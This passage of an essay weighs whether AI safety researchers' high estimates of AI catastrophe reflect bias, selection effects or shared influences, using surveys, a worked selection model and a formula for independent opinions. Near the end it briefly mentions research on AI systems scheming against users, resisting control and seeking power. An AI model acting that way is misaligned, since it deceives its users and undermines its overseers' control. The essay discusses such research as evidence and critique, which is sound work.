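Grace also considers the charge that she might bias the survey to please her funders. She replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to do anything special to get it. A critic could answer that the money may be easy to find because donors like the results. Her stronger point is that much of the money, about $100,000, went to paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each so that people with no interest in the subject would answer too. A researcher who wanted an alarming result would have done better not to pay respondents.

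Neither reply helps if people don't know how to express a small risk as a number. In an earlier study by a different team, some participants saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, before giving their answers as "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages, a larger difference than any salary has been shown to make. Grace knows of only one study with this result, and points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

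In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed over 4,000 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, while about 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs.

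This is consistent with the other surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about unemployment, which she considers almost certain. It suggests that many researchers who would put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% don't treat it as the main problem with AI. Leo works on that risk every day, so he differs from them more than his estimate suggests.

### Estimates from inside the field

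People who work on these risks give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

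The question didn't mention AI, so these aren't strictly AI catastrophe estimates. One attendee was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which the attendee thought might not be bad.

When the results appeared online, a reader complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by some of its leading proponents, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser agreed that this had some effect but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. Another reader listed groups that such an event might leave out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers.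 More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the average and more academics would probably have lowered it, so the guest list could have biased the result in either direction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other experts in a single survey. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than giving probabilities.

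| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, and much larger than the gap between people in industry and academics. A critic could see the effect of a safety salary in this table, but it includes only ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

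Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their other goals are. Learning about these ideas may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out. In the second case, their jobs and their reading both result from a belief they already had.

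### How a field can be alarmed without anyone being biased

Suppose that 1,000 people weigh the question honestly, with nothing to gain from the answer. 600 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 300 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 50%, so the mean is 8.6%. Some then go to work on AI safety. The work pays badly, so mostly the worried take it. Only 1% of the least worried group join, compared with 10% of the middle group and 40% of the most worried.

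The field now has 76 members, and their mean estimate is about 30%, more than triple the 8.6% figure. Nobody has changed their mind, so the difference comes from who joined. This is called a selection effect, and an outsider might mistake it for an effect of the job.

Then donors arrive and salaries rise. The most worried people still join at the same rate, but 20% of the middle group and 5% of the least worried group now join.

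| Estimate | Number of people | Join without funding | Join with funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| **Mean estimate** | 8.6% | 30% | 20% |
| **Median estimate** | 1% | 50% | 10% |

Funding lowers the field's mean estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by ten percentage points and the median by forty, because it attracts people who wouldn't have joined out of worry alone. This would change if employers preferred alarmed applicants. If the institutes turned away everyone who said 1%, the mean would be 26%.

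The money could also bias people after they join. Suppose the 60 people who came in at 10% drift up to 20% because of their jobs. The field's mean is then 25%, still lower than it was before there was any money. So incentives may have inflated people's estimates even if the average fell, and a rise in the average might only mean that the field had become choosier about whom it took in.

Selection continues after people join. For example, 100 researchers might all put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. Over five years, new evidence moves half of them up to 30% and half down to 10%, so their mean is unchanged. If 40% of the less worried half leave, but only 10% of the more worried half do, the mean among those who remain is 22%.

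The audience at a public event at Harvard is a real example of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who are already worried have more reason to attend such an event, and attending doesn't earn them a salary. Part of the gap may also come from slight differences in the question's wording and from the considerable progress in AI during the two years between the surveys.

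The model is another reason not to treat the early figures as typical. They joined when there was little funding, so mostly people who were very worried would have been willing to join. Even if they were all honest, their estimates would tend to be higher than those of other people who had considered the same arguments.

It also limits what an outsider can learn from the field's average. In the example, all 1,000 people thought equally hard about the question, so the 76 who joined know nothing that the other 924 don't. Anyone who already knew the larger group's estimates would have no reason to move from 8.6% towards 30%. Real safety researchers go on to study the question, so their later estimates may deserve more weight than those of people who didn't.

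### How many independent opinions there are

Agreement within a field is weaker evidence if its members learned from one another. Many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped draw them into the field. The magazine Transformer describes a community in which a few donors pay for much of the training and research, and in which safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area usually have close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same small set of organisations. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both the field and Transformer, so the magazine had no financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

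Alvin Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. If the guru makes a prediction and a thousand followers repeat it, outsiders have no more reason to believe it than when he was alone. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that dependence is not always so complete. A person can take a belief from someone else and still check it against what she knows, listen for objections and be ready to give it up, in which case her agreement gives outsiders some additional reason to believe it. Leo, who absorbed his colleagues' view over lunch, is close to being a follower, unlike a graduate who heard the same view at the same table and spent a year looking for flaws in it.

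A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much dependence matters. Suppose that *n* people each estimate something and that all of them are equally reliable. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. If *r* is 0, one person's error says nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make exactly the same error. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

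*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula works because averaging cancels out only the errors people don't share. If *n* people's errors each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the error in their average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent people, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in people's errors comes from something they all share, such as the same essays and teachers. For the 59 people who attended the summit and published their answers, the formula gives 59/30, or about two independent opinions.

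| Correlation between errors | 59 people count as | 1,580 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When people's errors are strongly correlated, adding more people from the same circle adds almost no evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, a circle of any size counts as at most two independent people. Adding 59 people from an unconnected circle would double the total to about four.

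The correlation among safety researchers' errors is hard to measure, because nobody knows the right answer and so nobody can observe the errors. A mistake that everyone shares doesn't produce any disagreement, so the wide spread in the summit answers, a standard deviation of 24 points, doesn't show that the respondents thought independently. The standard error of the 59 people's mean would be about 3 points if their errors were independent, but about 24 points if the correlation were 0.5, because the shared error would then typically be as large as the visible disagreement.

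If most academics dismissed the subject because everyone in their department did, the sceptics' low estimates weren't independent either. The 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey work in many countries and subfields, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of people at one summit. But even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would make their estimates only about as informative as ten independent ones.

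It helps Leo's defenders if his belief came from Yudkowsky through a chain of colleagues, because it then began with someone whom money didn't persuade. But the more faithfully Leo copied that belief, the less independent evidence his agreement provides for it. His salary is also the reason he was having lunch with Yudkowsky's readers instead of people who would have told him not to worry.

### People who rely on newer evidence

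Some people became alarmed because of AI systems that didn't exist in 2015. Their opinions depend less on the early figures' views, so they add more evidence beyond those views.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are probably the best examples. Alexander notes that both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving his job at Google. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been publishing their arguments for over twenty years by then, so the timing suggests that recent progress in AI changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Neither of them needed a safety institute for his career or reputation. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, has seen the same progress and isn't worried.

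Employees of AI companies also cite recent progress. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Their statement refers to the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, writes that after a decade in AI she is still surprised by its progress, however often she updates her predictions. Another, Dawn Song, cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Anyone with the skills to run such a test can check the result, regardless of who pays Song.

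Opinion among AI researchers in general may have shifted too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one. The questions were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Researchers can also want to slow down while thinking catastrophe is unlikely.

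People who rely on the same new evidence can still make the same mistake. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with ape-language research from fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that concerned researchers may be prone to motivated reasoning, and that a small, close-knit group writes most of the alarming studies. A former OpenAI researcher describes the opposite bias, saying the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Both biases could affect the evidence Leo reads.

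The new evidence is also mostly about what AI can do. To get from there to extinction, people still need a reason to think that very capable systems would work against human interests, and the early figures supplied the best-known arguments for that. AI researchers seem less sure of this part. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, the only one that the median researcher considered less likely than an even chance was taking action to gain power. Someone who became worried after using a powerful new model may therefore have independent evidence about its abilities while depending on Bostrom or Yudkowsky for the conclusion that those abilities could be fatal. (Experiments in which models resist control are evidence about this too, but they are the ones that critics accuse of over-interpretation.)

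### A survey that could separate the explanations

Several surveys divide their respondents in ways that roughly separate early entrants from later ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers considered extremely bad outcomes. Since senior researchers mostly started earlier, this suggests that people who entered AI before and during the boom give similar answers. But the incentives to be alarmed are in AI safety, and entering AI research is not the same as entering that field.

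AI Impacts also reports a median of at least 5% among industry researchers and among academic researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of people in universities, companies and the public sector because they expected employers' incentives to matter. But sector is only a rough guide to those incentives, since a university researcher can be funded by safety donors and someone at a company can spend her career on translation software.

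Comparing old surveys of the field with new ones doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* tried to compare that survey with estimates from a conference on global catastrophic risks around 2008. The conference estimates covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, while the newer survey also covered disasters that happened after 2100 or left survivors. The commenter also thought it possible but unlikely that a wish for a more optimistic picture had affected the comparison.

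A better survey would ask people to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe before they joined the field and every year afterward. It would also record when they first became worried, what they had read, and who paid them. If selection explained the whole gap between safety researchers and everyone else, the people who joined would have given high estimates from the start. If a researcher had said 3% when applying and 15% a year later, selection couldn't explain the change.

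The survey should also include people who applied and didn't get in. A programme as competitive as MATS must reject many applicants who are almost as good as those it accepts. Suppose the last 200 people to get in and the first 200 to miss out both start with a mean estimate of 20% for the chance of AI catastrophe. Three years later, the mean is 30% among those who got in and 22% among those who missed out. Evidence that reached both groups could explain two points of the accepted group's rise, but joining the field probably caused the other eight.

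Those eight points would still include both what the successful applicants had learned and any effect of their salaries and friends. To separate the two, the researchers could give everyone a description of the same experiment, with an alarming result in half of the copies and a reassuring result in the rest, and ask them to rate the method. If successful applicants marked down the reassuring version much more than unsuccessful ones did, and the two groups' ratings of both versions had matched when they applied, then joining had made the successful applicants judge reassuring evidence less fairly.

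Even that wouldn't show whether money or friendship was responsible. To find out, a donor would have to choose some successful applicants at random and guarantee their salaries for ten years, whatever they concluded. If the guarantee made them judge reassuring results more fairly, the fear of losing their pay had been biasing them. If it made no difference, the more likely cause would be their colleagues' approval, or they might have come to expect alarming results because they had seen so many.
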